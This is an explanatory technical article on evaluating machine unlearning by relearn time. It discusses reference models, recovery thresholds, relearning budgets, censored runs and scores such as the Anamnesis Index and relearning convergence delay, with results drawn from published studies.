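# Relearn time as a test of whether a model has forgotten, and how seeds and tuning change the result

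## Unlearning and the idea of measuring forgetting by relearning

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model without training a new one from scratch. One way to check the result is to train the unlearned model on the removed data again and measure its relearn time, which is how long its performance takes to recover. A fast recovery suggests that the model still held much of what it was supposed to have lost.

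According to *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026), Cao and Yang coined the term "unlearning" in 2015. Most early work responded to data-protection law, above all the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their data erased. Deleting a record from a database does not change a model already trained on it. Researchers have since pursued unlearning for other purposes, such as undoing the effect of mislabelled or poisoned data, or removing copyrighted books or knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

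### How training works

A neural network is a long calculation whose results depend on many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, the network makes predictions on a batch of examples, and a formula turns its errors into a single number, the loss. The training program then works out which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, and moves it a little that way. Each such update is a step. An epoch is one full pass through the training data, so 50,000 images in batches of 100 make 500 steps per epoch. The size of each move depends on the learning rate, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes as a multiplier on the change to each weight.

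Training also depends on chance, because the weights start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order. A random number generator sets both, and its starting number, the seed, determines every number it produces. Training again with another seed gives different weights, even if the two networks end up about equally accurate.

### What counts as having forgotten

The forget set is the training data whose influence must be removed, and the retain set is the rest of it. The original model was trained on both. An unlearning method turns it into the unlearned model, which is judged against the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

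Retraining a model without the deleted data is an exact way to unlearn. In their survey *Machine Unlearning*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) judge that it takes too much time and computation for most real services, increasingly so as datasets and models grow. Another exact scheme reduces the computation by training several models on separate portions of the data and combining their answers, so that a deletion request means retraining only the models that were trained on the record. In *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it*, Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues point out that in the worst case even schemes of this kind need about as much computation as plain retraining, and that they may perform worse.

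Approximate unlearning adjusts the original model's weights, for instance by training it to increase its loss on the forget set. The hope is to get a model close to the one retraining would have produced, with much less computation.

Retraining with a different seed gives different weights, so there is no single retrained model for the unlearned model to be close to. The unlearned model itself depends on two seeds, which *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) distinguishes: the training seed used for the original model, and the unlearning seed, which governs any randomness in the unlearning method. The formal definition therefore compares two probability distributions, one over the models that retraining could produce and one over the models that unlearning could produce.

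Zhao and colleagues use a version that borrows from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation can reveal about any one person's data. Take any region B of the space of possible weights. Let R(B) be the probability that retraining gives a model in that region, and U(B) the probability that unlearning does. The method is an (ε, δ)-unlearner if, for every B,

R(B) ≤ e^ε · U(B) + δ  and  U(B) ≤ e^ε · R(B) + δ.

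If ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions are identical and the unlearning is exact. If ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, any region is at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other. For most approximate methods, nobody can prove a useful bound like this, so researchers rely on measurements instead.

Under this definition, unlearning only has to remove residual information, meaning whatever the weights hold about the forget set beyond what the model would have learned from the retain set alone. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Net* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) gives the example of a dataset of faces. Even without looking at the model, anyone can guess that the removed pictures show people with two eyes, so unlearning doesn't have to remove that information.

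Triantafillou and colleagues would call this narrower goal "untraining". They want to keep "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, even when the forget set contains only a few examples of it. The goal determines the reference model, since a model that has forgotten a concept should resemble one trained without any example of it. The two goals are the same when the forget set contains every example of the concept, such as an entire class of images.

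### Why low accuracy on the forget set is weak evidence

The simplest measurement is accuracy on the forget set, but lower accuracy isn't always better. A network that never saw a particular photograph of a cat may well recognise it after learning from other cat photographs. When Golatkar and colleagues retrained a network without 100 images from one class, it still got about 81% of those images right. An unlearned model that got them all wrong would be further from the retrained network's behaviour, and perhaps easier to detect.

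A wrong answer also doesn't show that anything has left the weights. For example, an image classifier might have ten classes, one of them dogs. All the layers except the last turn a picture x into a list of numbers, its features φ(x). The last layer has one row of weights w per class, and the score for that class is the dot product w · φ(x). The network answers with the class that scores highest. If we delete the row for dogs, the network can no longer answer "dog", so its accuracy on dogs is zero. But every other weight is unchanged, including those that turn pictures of dogs into features typical of dogs.

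In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) ran standard unlearning methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but let the methods change only the network's last layer. One method, which trains the network on random labels for the forget set, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and left accuracy on the other nine at 93.4%. When the same method could change the whole network, it also reached 0% but left the other classes at 92.9%, so changing only the last layer did slightly better on these two measures.

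They then tested networks that had gone through full unlearning. They froze the features and trained a new last layer, called a linear probe, on all ten classes. After random-label unlearning, the probe identified the forgotten class 92.5% of the time, compared with 94.0% for the original model. The retrained reference model still reached 77.4%, even though it was trained without that class, because features that distinguish nine classes also help distinguish a tenth. *UnAct* (2026) reports an even narrower gap. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, a probe scored at least 0.98 for the forgotten class after every unlearning method, and at least 0.96 on the retrained model. A probe's score on a forgotten class therefore means little without the retrained model's score for comparison.

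### Relearning as a test

Relearn time is used to test whether an unlearning method has removed knowledge or only hidden it, by measuring how much training the model needs to recover it. A little training should be enough if the knowledge was only hidden, while a model that has lost it should need about as much as one that never had it.

If we replace the deleted row with random numbers and train on a picture of a dog with the usual cross-entropy loss, the first step adds η(1 − p)φ(x) to the row, where η is the learning rate, p is the probability the network currently gives to "dog", and φ(x) is the vector of features the earlier layers compute from the picture. Other dogs have similar features, so moving the row in this direction raises their scores too, and a few steps may be enough to relearn the class. A network whose earlier layers do not distinguish dogs from other classes has to change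 those layers as well, which takes longer.

Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026), in *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?*, proved a related result for models in general. Suppose that an unlearned and a retrained model give identical outputs on a set of inputs but compute different features. Give each a single training step on one example, changing only the last layer. Their outputs on another input now differ by

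η · ‖g‖ · |r − u|,

where ‖g‖ is the size of the error signal from the example (the same for both models, since their outputs agreed), r is the product of the retrained model's features for the two inputs, and u is the same product in the unlearned model. The two models stay in agreement after every such step only if r and u match for every pair of inputs. This is a result about one step on the last layer, and it leaves open which of the two models would relearn faster. In their experiments with eight unlearning methods on image classifiers, however, the mismatch in features on the forget data tracked how far a model strayed from retraining after partial relearning.

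Golatkar and colleagues call anything computed from a model's weights a "readout function", and they prove that no readout can separate two distributions of models more sharply than the weights themselves do. Relearn time is a readout, so if unlearning were exact, unlearned models and retrained references would have the same distribution of relearn times. A clear difference between them therefore counts against the claim of forgetting. Equal relearn times do not prove the claim, because another readout might still differ.

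Psychologists had the idea long before. Hermann Ebbinghaus, in experiments that he published in 1885, memorised lists of nonsense syllables, waited, and then timed himself learning them again to the same standard. His measure was "savings", which Murre and Chessa (2022), in *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure*, write as

Q = (L − L′) / L,

with L the time for the first learning and L′ the time for the second. If relearning takes half as long, savings are 0.5. If it takes just as long, they are 0, and nothing useful remains. In one of his series, material that Ebbinghaus had not studied before took him 1,270 seconds to learn, while material that he had gone through 64 times the day before took 454. Relearning came to neural networks in 1989, when Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old task as a network trains on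 a new one; *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?* (2021) gives theirs as the first such use.

Ebbinghaus could compare each relearning with his own first attempt. A test of unlearning compares two different models, so it has to rule out that one is simply better prepared for that kind of material. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) controls for this with a closely matched model. Zhou trained a small language model on invented facts, then on other material until it had partly forgotten them. The matched model was trained on the same names and answers, but never on the pairings between them. During relearning, the model previously trained on the facts improved faster than the matched model with each of three seeds. It also needed about 18% fewer updates to relearn those facts than to learn entirely new ones. Because it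 had only partly forgotten the facts, it started with a small lead, but the advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for that lead.

### The 2020 experiment

Golatkar and colleagues brought relearning to the problem of unlearning in a 2020 paper at CVPR, a computer-vision conference. They illustrated their method on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ran the main comparisons on CIFAR-10 and Lacuna-10, their own set of ten celebrities' faces. The networks were small by today's standards. The researchers trained each network first on a related dataset with 100 classes, then on the ten-class one, and then tried to make it forget either a whole class or 100 images from one class.

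Golatkar and colleagues compared two methods of their own with four simple baselines. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set, on the assumption that the network will forget the rest. The negative-gradient method trains on everything but reverses the direction of the updates for the forget set. The random-label method shuffles the labels of the forget set and trains on those. "Hiding" overwrites the forgotten class's row in the last layer with random numbers. Their own two methods scrub the network by adding noise to its weights, with the most noise going to the weights whose exact values matter least for the retain set. One calculates the amounts of noise from the Fisher information, a standard measure of sensitivity, and the other finds them by optimisation.

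The error rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent and averaged over three seeds, were as follows.

| Model | Forget set: whole class | Forget set: 100 images | Retain set, after forgetting the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Retrained reference | 100 | 19.3 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Negative gradient | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random labels | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
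| Hiding | 100 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Fisher noise | 100 | 23.3 | 2.6 |
| Variational noise | 100 | 6.3 | 2.3 |

When forgetting the whole class, the negative-gradient method matched the retrained reference on both measures, and random labels came fairly close. When forgetting the 100 images, both methods still had 0% error on them, so error alone showed that they had failed. Golatkar and colleagues then trained each model again with the forgotten data included and recorded the first epoch at which the loss fell below a fixed threshold. All the baselines reached it quickly. The two noise methods took longer, closer to the time taken by the network that had never seen the data. Golatkar and colleagues concluded that the baselines had changed the outputs but removed very little information from the weights.

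The random-label method could also have made the images it was meant to forget easier for an attacker to pick out. The network's confidence on those images clustered around the level of random guessing, unlike a retrained network's.

The slower relearning of networks scrubbed with noise is harder to interpret, because the noise also damaged the networks. Their error rate on retained data was 2 to 3%, where the retrained reference made no errors, and it rose to 8 to 9% when the task was to forget 100 images. A damaged network may relearn slowly even if it still holds the information, so the experiment does not show whether forgetting or damage slowed the relearning.

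Later studies of features support the finding on random labels better than the one on negative gradients. *An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (2024) found that the features of random-label networks still looked much like the original model's. Gradient ascent, which is closely related to the negative-gradient method, left features scattered much as they are after retraining. Gao and colleagues likewise found that after NegGrad+, another variant of the negative-gradient method, a linear probe recovered the forgotten CIFAR-10 class 67.1% of the time, compared with 77.4% for the retrained reference.

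## Running a relearn-time test

During relearning, the tester measures the unlearned model's performance on the removed data at intervals. Plotting this performance against the amount of training gives the relearning curve. The relearn time is the amount of training at which the curve first reaches a fixed loss or accuracy, called the recovery threshold. Because a model may never reach the threshold, the tester also sets a relearning budget, which specifies the relearning data and a maximum number of steps. The tester repeats the procedure on the original model and the retrained reference for comparison.

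Published protocols differ at almost every step. The 2020 test by Golatkar and colleagues trained on the whole training set for at most 50 epochs and used a loss threshold. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks*, trained on the forget set alone and counted the epochs until the loss on it reached a threshold. Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026), in *Learning with Unlearning*, trained on the forget set for five epochs, with no threshold, and reported the accuracy on it after each epoch alongside the accuracy of the retrained reference.

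### Copying the model and preparing the references

Relearning changes the weights, so the tester works on a copy and keeps the unlearned model unchanged for other measurements and repeat runs. If the unlearning method deleted the forgotten class's row in the last layer, the copy needs a new row before it can predict that class again. A reference model that never had the row needs one too. The relearning seed determines the new row's random starting values and the order of the relearning data, so using the same seed for every model removes one source of chance differences.

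The test has to include the retrained reference because a model that has never seen the data can also learn it quickly. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Source-Free Class Relearning* (2026), networks retrained without a class started with 0% accuracy on it and reached between 19.6% and 89.4% after relearning with an earlier method called PRA. Networks unlearned with SCRUB, which trains a network to differ from the original model's answers on the forget set and match them elsewhere, reached between 1.4% and 65.3% after the same relearning. Someone who tested only SCRUB might have taken the 65% as proof that it had failed, even though networks that had never seen the class reached higher accuracy.

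Retrained models vary with the seed, so the test needs several of them. *AI Engram* (2026) used five seeds for each unlearning method, with original and retrained models on corresponding seeds. It also compared retrained models from different seeds with each other. Even these did not match perfectly, which gave a realistic ceiling for the unlearning methods. That comparison covered accuracy and features, but the same setup works for relearn times. Relearning with several retrained models shows how much the times vary when there is no residual information.

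The original model has forgotten nothing, so it marks the other end of the scale and helps check whether the test works. In one test, Vahedifar and colleagues tried to make a model forget a subclass of CIFAR-100, a collection of photographs in 100 classes, while the broader label that covered it stayed in use. Before relearning, the original model got 77.0% of the forget set right and the retrained reference got 23.3%. After five epochs of training on the forget set, the original model's score had fallen to 32.7% and the reference's had risen to 41.3%. The original model now scored below a model that had never seen the data before relearning, so a low score after relearning is not evidence of forgetting in that setting.

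### Choosing the relearning data

Training on the whole training set, as Golatkar and colleagues did according to their implementation notes, imitates what would happen if someone put the deleted data back. In their main text, they describe this more loosely as retraining "on the forgotten data". The retained examples keep the rest of the network stable while the model relearns the forgotten ones. But they also repair any damage that unlearning did, so the relearning curve reflects both this repair and the recovery of the forgotten data. The tester also needs the entire retain set and spends most of the computation on it. If the forget set is 100 images out of 50,000, most batches of 100 contain none of them.

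Training on the forget set alone takes much less compute, and every step uses the removed data. It has a serious weakness when the forget set is a single class, because a network can get every example right by always predicting that class. The following results from Vahedifar and colleagues give the forget-set accuracy, in per cent, of a convolutional network that had to forget one class of CIFAR-10.

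| Model | Before relearning | After 1 epoch | After 5 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 93.5 | 50.9 | 95.1 |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 0.0 | 57.7 |
| Amnesiac | 0.0 | 100 | 100 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
| Vahedifar and colleagues' method | 0.0 | 0.8 | 94.3 |

The Amnesiac method damaged the network so badly that its accuracy on the ten-class test set was 10%, the same as guessing. Yet one epoch of relearning raised its accuracy on the forget set to 100%. This is weak evidence that the network had retained what it was meant to forget, because it may have simply started to give the same answer for every input. Measuring accuracy on the retained classes during relearning would show whether this had happened.

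The original model's result is also odd, because its accuracy on the class fell by almost half after an epoch of training on only that class, and then recovered. One possible cause is batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales features using averages over recent batches. Batches from a single class shift those averages away from the values the rest of the network has adapted to.

A compromise is to mix retained examples into the relearning data. In a separate set of experiments on CIFAR-100, Vahedifar and colleagues trained for one epoch on the forget set plus an equal number of retained examples. The original model's accuracy on the forgotten class rose from 83.0% to 95.7%. When the original model in their main CIFAR-100 experiment trained on the forget set alone, its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 36.0%. The starting accuracies differ, so the comparison is rough, but the mixed data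 clearly avoided that drop.

The mixed data also separated the models well. After one epoch, the retrained reference was still at 0%, and so was a network unlearned with the researchers' full method. That method sorts weights by how much the retained and the forgotten data depend on them, then resets those that matter mainly for the forgotten data. Without the reset, the network was back up to 96.0% after that epoch.

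The tester can also retrain the model on only part of the forget set, or on related data such as new photographs of the same class. Related data may be the only option after a real deletion request, because an organisation that has erased the records can no longer train on them. Recovery after training on a few related photographs shows that the ability is easy to bring back, but not that the weights still hold anything about the particular photographs that were deleted.

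This choice affects which examples to score. Scoring the same examples that the model relearns is simple and possible under all three protocols, but any network with enough capacity can memorise a hundred pictures from scratch. Some of the improvement is then new learning, which the tester can only allow for by looking at how fast the retrained reference improves. Scoring held-out examples reduces this problem. Suppose the forget set has 100 photographs, and each model relearns 50 and is scored on the other 50. If the unlearned model improves more on the held-out 50 than retrained references do, the extra improvement can't come from seeing those photographs during relearning.

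For a forgotten class, the held-out examples could instead be photographs that were never in the training set. Scores on these show whether the network can recognise the class again. Scores on the unused half of the forget set can also reflect traces of the individual pictures, because the original model trained on them. Scoring the network on both sets would help to separate recognition of the class from memory of those pictures.

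### Fixing the training settings

All the models must relearn under the same settings, because the choice of optimiser and learning rate can alter the result a great deal. The optimiser turns the loss into changes to the weights. Golatkar and colleagues had the network relearn at a constant rate of 0.01, the rate they had originally used to train it on the ten-class data. Keeping the original settings makes relearning comparable with learning the first time. Vahedifar and colleagues used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the size of each weight's changes, with a learning rate of 0.0001.

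The tester also has to fix the batch size, any random cropping or flipping of images, any penalty on large weights, and which layers may change. If the network uses batch normalisation, the tester must decide whether its running averages may update. Golatkar and colleagues kept theirs fixed when they trained on the ten-class data. Fixed averages protect the network from the effect of one-class batches, but letting them update is closer to how most people would train it.

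### Setting the recovery threshold

The threshold can be an accuracy or a loss. Accuracy is easier to understand, and it works well for a forgotten class, where the retrained reference starts near 0% and the original model may be above 90%. It works less well for a random selection of examples, because the retrained reference also gets most of them right. In the MNIST experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the original model scored 98.3% on the forget set and the retrained reference 97.2% (measured by micro F1, which equals accuracy when every image has exactly one label). An accuracy threshold would have had to fit in that gap of about one percentage point to distinguish the models.

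Loss is more sensitive than accuracy because it depends on how much probability the network gives to the right answer, so it can keep falling after every answer is correct. For the same reason, a few examples on which the network is confidently wrong can dominate the average. An unlearning method that deliberately raises the loss also leaves the model further from the threshold when relearning begins, even if it has removed no information.

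A natural threshold is the original model's performance. In their survey, Li and colleagues define relearn time as the number of epochs the unlearned model needs to regain the original model's accuracy on the removed data. They also cite an earlier warning from Chundawat and colleagues that an unlearned model may recover most of its accuracy quickly and then take a very long time to recover the rest. Its relearn time would be long, so the model would appear to have forgotten the data even though it had regained most of its accuracy after a few epochs.

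Zhang and colleagues had the opposite problem. Their first threshold was the original model's loss on the forget set, and most methods reached it within one epoch, so they chose a lower threshold that separated the methods. The table below gives the relearn times in epochs. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs. The last row is Zhang and colleagues' own method, which estimates the retrained model and adds enough noise to cover the error in the estimate.

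| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retrained reference | 25 | 17 | 7 |
| Fine-tuning | 17 | 14 | 7 |
| Negative gradient | 21 | 17 | 9 |
| Fisher noise | 21 | 14 | 9 |
| L-CODEC | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Certified unlearning | 24 | 25 | 9 |

These numbers depend on a threshold that the researchers picked because it produced differences. They used three seeds and gave standard deviations for their other measurements, but not for relearn time. A gap of one or two epochs, which is the whole range on SVHN, may therefore mean nothing.

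If the threshold is below the original model's loss, even the original model would need more training to reach it, so part of each relearn time is spent fitting the forget set more closely than the original model did. The results do not include the original model's relearn time, which would have shown how large that part is. On MNIST, the fine-tuned model took 17 epochs to relearn the forget set and the retrained reference took 25. If the original model had also taken 17, fine-tuning would have caused no forgetting by this measure, but if it had taken 5, fine-tuning would have covered more than half the gap between the original model and the retrained reference.

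A tester can avoid tailoring the threshold to the methods by setting it before relearning any unlearned model. This requires only the original model and the retrained reference. A useful threshold is one that both reach within the training budget, but at clearly different times.

### How the threshold can reverse a ranking

Even a threshold that separates the references may decide which of two unlearned models looks better. Suppose that the loss on the forget set falls exponentially during relearning,

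L(t) = L₀ · exp(−kt),

where t is the number of epochs, L₀ is the loss at the start and k is the speed of relearning. Setting L(t) equal to a threshold τ and solving for t gives the relearn time:

t = ln(L₀ / τ) / k.

Model A starts at a loss of 2 and relearns at speed 0.5. Model B starts higher, at 4, but relearns faster, at 0.8.

| Threshold | Model A | Model B | First to recover |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
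| 1.0 | ln(2) / 0.5 = 1.39 epochs | ln(4) / 0.8 = 1.73 epochs | A |
| 0.1 | ln(20) / 0.5 = 5.99 epochs | ln(40) / 0.8 = 4.61 epochs | B |

The choice of loss threshold can change which of the same two models seems to have forgotten more. B takes longer to reach a threshold of 1.0, but A takes longer to reach 0.1. The curves cross after ln(2) / 0.3 = 2.31 epochs, at a loss of about 0.63, so A is first to reach any threshold above 0.63 and B is first to reach any threshold below it.

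Doubling the starting loss adds ln(2) / k epochs to the relearn time, whatever the threshold, because ln(2L₀ / τ) = ln(L₀ / τ) + ln(2). For a model that relearns at speed 0.5, that is 1.39 epochs. An unlearning method could therefore add more than an epoch to the relearn time by making the model more confidently wrong, without slowing its relearning. The added time is a smaller share of the total when the threshold is low. If the starting loss doubles from 2 to 4, the added time is half of the relearn time at a threshold of 1.0, but less than a fifth at 0.1.

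Real curves are not exact exponentials, but they can cross in the same way. In their implementation section, Golatkar and colleagues mention "a certain threshold" without giving its value or making clear whether they averaged the loss over the forget set or over all the data they were training on. Their ranking of the methods may well hold at other thresholds, but nobody can check this from the relearn times alone.

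### Choosing the unit of time and the budget

Testers can measure relearn time in epochs, steps or seconds. The length of an epoch depends on the relearning data. With batches of 100, an epoch takes 500 steps on all of CIFAR-10's training images, 50 on one class of 5,000 images, and one on a forget set of 100. In each case the model sees every forgotten example once per epoch, so epochs are useful for measuring how many exposures it needs. Steps are better for comparing runs on datasets of different sizes, as long as the batch size stays the same. Ten epochs in Golatkar and colleagues' protocol, for example, is a very different amount of training from ten in Zhang and colleagues'.

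Relearn time in seconds shows how long it takes in practice to bring the data back, and can be used to compare networks whose steps take different amounts of computation. It also depends on the machine and on what else is running on it. Vahedifar and colleagues timed their unlearning methods while running three jobs at once on one processor, and the standard deviations were between 21% and 72% of the average times. Relearning would be just as hard to time under those conditions. In *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, Tran and Woo (2026) also criticize earlier tests that used seconds because a single duration gives little insight into how the model learns.

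The budget has to cover enough epochs for differences to appear. In the CIFAR-10 table above, Vahedifar and colleagues' method and SCRUB were both within a percentage point of the retrained reference after one epoch, so a tester who stopped there would have judged both nearly perfect. By the fifth epoch, Vahedifar and colleagues' method was 37 points above the reference and SCRUB was 27 points below it.

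Ideally, the budget is also large enough for the reference to reach the threshold. After five epochs, the retrained convolutional network had reached 57.7%, but when Vahedifar and colleagues repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, a deeper network, the reference was still at 0.1%. If the threshold had been 50%, for example, the ResNet-18 run would have been censored, meaning that it ended before the model reached the threshold. The relearn time of a censored run is known only to exceed the budget, so such runs need their own statistical methods.

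But more relearning does not always improve the test. In another experiment, Vahedifar and colleagues split CIFAR-10 into five two-class tasks and trained each model for one epoch on the forgotten class and its partner. Every model, including the retrained reference, then scored between 76% and 99%. The task was so easy to learn that one epoch was enough to hide any difference between the models. Measuring within that epoch might have revealed one.

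### Evaluating the model and recording the first crossing

The tester should evaluate the model before any relearning, since a model that already meets the threshold has a relearn time of zero. The tester then pauses training at set intervals and measures performance on the same examples each time, without changing the weights. The average training loss over an epoch is a poor substitute because it combines results from different weights as the model changes.

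Evaluating once per epoch takes little computation but can miss differences between models. If we check models A and B only at the end of each epoch, both are above a loss of 1.0 after the first and below it after the second, so both get a relearn time of 2 and the difference between 1.39 and 1.73 is lost. Zhang and colleagues may have had the same problem when most of their methods recovered within one epoch. Evaluating every few steps might have separated the methods at the original threshold, without a smaller one. Since curves usually change fastest at the start, the tester can save computation by evaluating often at first and less often later.

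The relearn time is the first evaluation at which the model meets the threshold. The model may have crossed the threshold at any point since the previous evaluation, so the interval between evaluations limits the precision of the result. The loss may also dip below the threshold once and then rise above it again. Taking the first crossing is simple and catches even a brief recovery. Requiring the model to stay past the threshold for several evaluations in a row makes a chance dip less likely to count, but uses more of the budget. Either rule is reasonable if the tester fixes it beforehand and applies it to every model.

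If a run ends after 50 epochs without crossing the threshold, the correct entry is "more than 50", not 50. The entire curve is also worth keeping, because other people can then try different thresholds or calculate a score from the whole curve, such as Tran and Woo's proposed total error over a fixed number of steps.

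## Turning a relearning curve into a score

A relearn time of 20 epochs is hard to interpret on its own, because it might be long for one dataset and short for another. It also depends on where the tester sets the threshold, because it uses only one point on the relearning curve. Researchers have proposed scores that divide the relearn time by a reference model's, or that use the whole curve. Each of these scores can fail in ways that the final number doesn't show.

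### The Anamnesis Index

Chundawat, Tarun and colleagues (2022), in *Zero-Shot Machine Unlearning*, proposed dividing the unlearned model's relearn time by the retrained reference's, since the scale of relearn times varies between models and datasets. They called the result the Anamnesis Index:

AIN = r(unlearned model, α) / r(retrained reference, α).

Here r(M, α) is the number of training batches that model M needs to come within α% of the original model's accuracy on the forgotten classes. The margin α keeps a slow final stretch of recovery from inflating the relearn time. Suppose the original model gets 90% of a class right and α is 5, so the target is 85%. If the unlearned model reaches the target after 120 batches and the reference model reaches it after 200, the index is 120/200 = 0.6.

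An index near 1 means that the unlearned model takes about as long to learn the class as a model that never saw the data. An index well below 1 suggests that information about the class remains. Chundawat and colleagues suggest that the unlearning method may then have changed only the last few layers, which is easy to reverse. A higher index is not always better, because an index well above 1 may mean that the method changed the weights so much that an outsider could detect the unlearning, which they call the Streisand effect.

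Chundawat and colleagues recommend setting α between 5 and 10%. With a very wide margin, both models reach the target almost at once and the index is always close to 1. With a very narrow one, the target is on the flat part of the curve, where a small error in measuring accuracy can greatly change when the curve crosses the target. An error of 1 point moves the crossing by half a batch if accuracy is rising by 2 points per batch near the target, but by 10 batches if it is rising by 0.1 points per batch.

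Later users have not always described the margin the same way. *CovarNav* (2023) follows the advice with α = 0.1 but defines r as the time to reach α% of the original accuracy. This is probably loose wording, but taken literally it would lower the target for a model with 90% accuracy from about 80% to 9% or less.

### When the reference recovers too quickly

Chundawat and colleagues tested the index on two unlearning methods that need no training data. Their Min-Max method creates noise images that raise the network's loss on the forgotten class and others that lower its loss on the remaining classes, then trains the network on both. Their gated transfer method trains a new, randomly initialized network to imitate the original on artificial images. A filter discards any image that the original network gives a 1% or higher probability of belonging to the forgotten class.

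The table below gives the results for forgetting one class in three convolutional networks, with α at 5%. Accuracies are percentages on the forgotten class. The gated networks all had 0% accuracy on that class before relearning.

| Network and dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy after Min-Max | Index, Min-Max | Index, gated transfer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AllCNN, CIFAR-10 | 87.5 | 5.1 | 0.11 | 0.81 |
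| AllCNN, SVHN | 95.2 | 42.3 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| AllCNN, MNIST | 99.6 | 0.0 | 0.31 | 0.65 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 65.3 | 24.0 | 24 | 211 |
| LeNet, SVHN | 81.4 | 89.7 | 1 | 1 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 99.6 | 99.4 | 1 | 1 |
| ResNet9, CIFAR-10 | 88.5 | 0.0 | 12 | 212 |
| ResNet9, SVHN | 87.1 | 49.7 | 2 | 143 |
| ResNet9, MNIST | 99.1 | 0.0 | 3 | 2 |

The AllCNN results are plausible. Both methods score below 1, and gated transfer comes closer to 1. The gated networks relearned faster than the reference, even though they started from random weights, because some information gets past the filter. When Chundawat and colleagues trained for longer, accuracy on the forgotten class often began to rise, so they kept a checkpoint from before that happened.

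The LeNet and ResNet9 results range from 1 to 212. Chundawat and colleagues call some of these values anomalous and explain that the retrained reference reached the target in one epoch. The values are all whole numbers, as they would be if every denominator were one. With a denominator of one, the index equals the unlearned model's relearn time, and one more epoch for the reference would halve it. For gated transfer with LeNet on CIFAR-10, the index would have fallen from 211 to about 106.

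The index is defined in batches, and even a single CIFAR-10 class fills about 20 batches of 256 images. Checking accuracy after each batch could therefore have given a denominator other than one.

The LeNet results on MNIST are misleading as well as unstable. After Min-Max unlearning, the network still recognised the forgotten class 99.37% of the time, compared with 99.59% originally. It was within the 5% margin before any relearning, so its relearn time and index should both have been zero. But it scored 1, the ideal value, presumably because one epoch was the shortest time the researchers recorded. The gated network, with 0% accuracy on the class, also scored 1. On SVHN, the Min-Max network recognised the forgotten class even better than the original had, and it also scored 1.

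Another possible cause of the three values above 100 is that the networks were damaged and so relearned slowly. All three came from gated networks whose accuracy on the retained classes had fallen, from 59.8% to 41.3% for LeNet on CIFAR-10, from 84.8% to 56.8% for ResNet9 on CIFAR-10, and from 82.8% to 39.4% for ResNet9 on SVHN. The training schedule could have slowed them further. It cut the learning rate to a tenth whenever accuracy failed to improve for two epochs, so a network that stalled had to continue at a lower rate than one that was still improving.

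If only one of the two runs is censored, the index still has a bound. Suppose the budget is 100 epochs. If the reference takes 40 and the unlearned model never reaches the target, the index is above 2.5. If the unlearned model takes 60 and the reference never reaches the target, the index is below 0.6, which is evidence that information remains. If neither model reaches the target, the index can't be bounded.

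### Comparing recovery after a fixed amount of training

Testers can avoid censored runs by relearning for a fixed number of steps and comparing how far each model recovers. *UNO* (2025) does this for image generators. It measures the share of generated images that show the forgotten class, before and after 50 updates, and divides the unlearned model's increase by the retrained reference's. Unlike with the Anamnesis Index, a ratio above 1 indicates fast recovery. Every unlearned model recovered less than the reference on MNIST and more than the reference on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces. Two benchmarks, *OpenUnlearning* (2025) for language models and *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) for models that also handle images, likewise compare recovery with that of a model trained only on the retain set.

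Dividing by the reference's recovery can still give a misleading ratio if the reference barely recovers. For example, if the share of forgotten-class images rises by 1 percentage point for the reference and 3 for the unlearned model, the ratio is 3, although both changes may be noise.

Using the original model as a second reference doesn't remove this problem. Kaleem (2026), in *Compared to What?*, places each unlearned model on a scale:

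position = (g(unlearned) − g(reference)) / (g(original) − g(reference)).

The gain g is how much more a model's accuracy on one half of the forget set rises after it relearns the other half than after it trains on unrelated facts. A model's position places its gain on a scale where the retrained reference is at 0 and the original model is at 1. When Kaleem tested RMU, which disrupts a language model's internal activations on the forget set, the unlearned model's position was 3.2, above the original model's 1.

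Kaleem warns that positions become unstable when the original and the reference barely differ, and used only one seed for the reference in this test. The difference is probably small here because the original model already answered every question about the forget set correctly, so its accuracy could not rise. This makes the original a poor upper reference for how much a model can gain, although it is a good one for how much a model knows.

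### Relearning convergence delay

Tran and Woo proposed adding up the model's error over the entire relearning run, which removes the need for a threshold. Let E(t) be its error on the forget set after t steps, and E* the error it would have after training on that set to completion. Their relearning convergence delay over K steps is

D = [E(0) − E*] + [E(1) − E*] + … + [E(K) − E*].

The full definition uses an integral over unlimited training time instead of a sum. The error can be a loss or the share of wrong answers. A model that recovers quickly has a small total because only the first few terms are large.

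For the exponential curves of models A and B in the earlier example, the area under the whole curve is L₀ / k, the starting loss divided by the speed of relearning. The delay is 2 / 0.5 = 4 for A and 4 / 0.8 = 5 for B, so B has the higher score, and this comparison doesn't depend on a choice of threshold.

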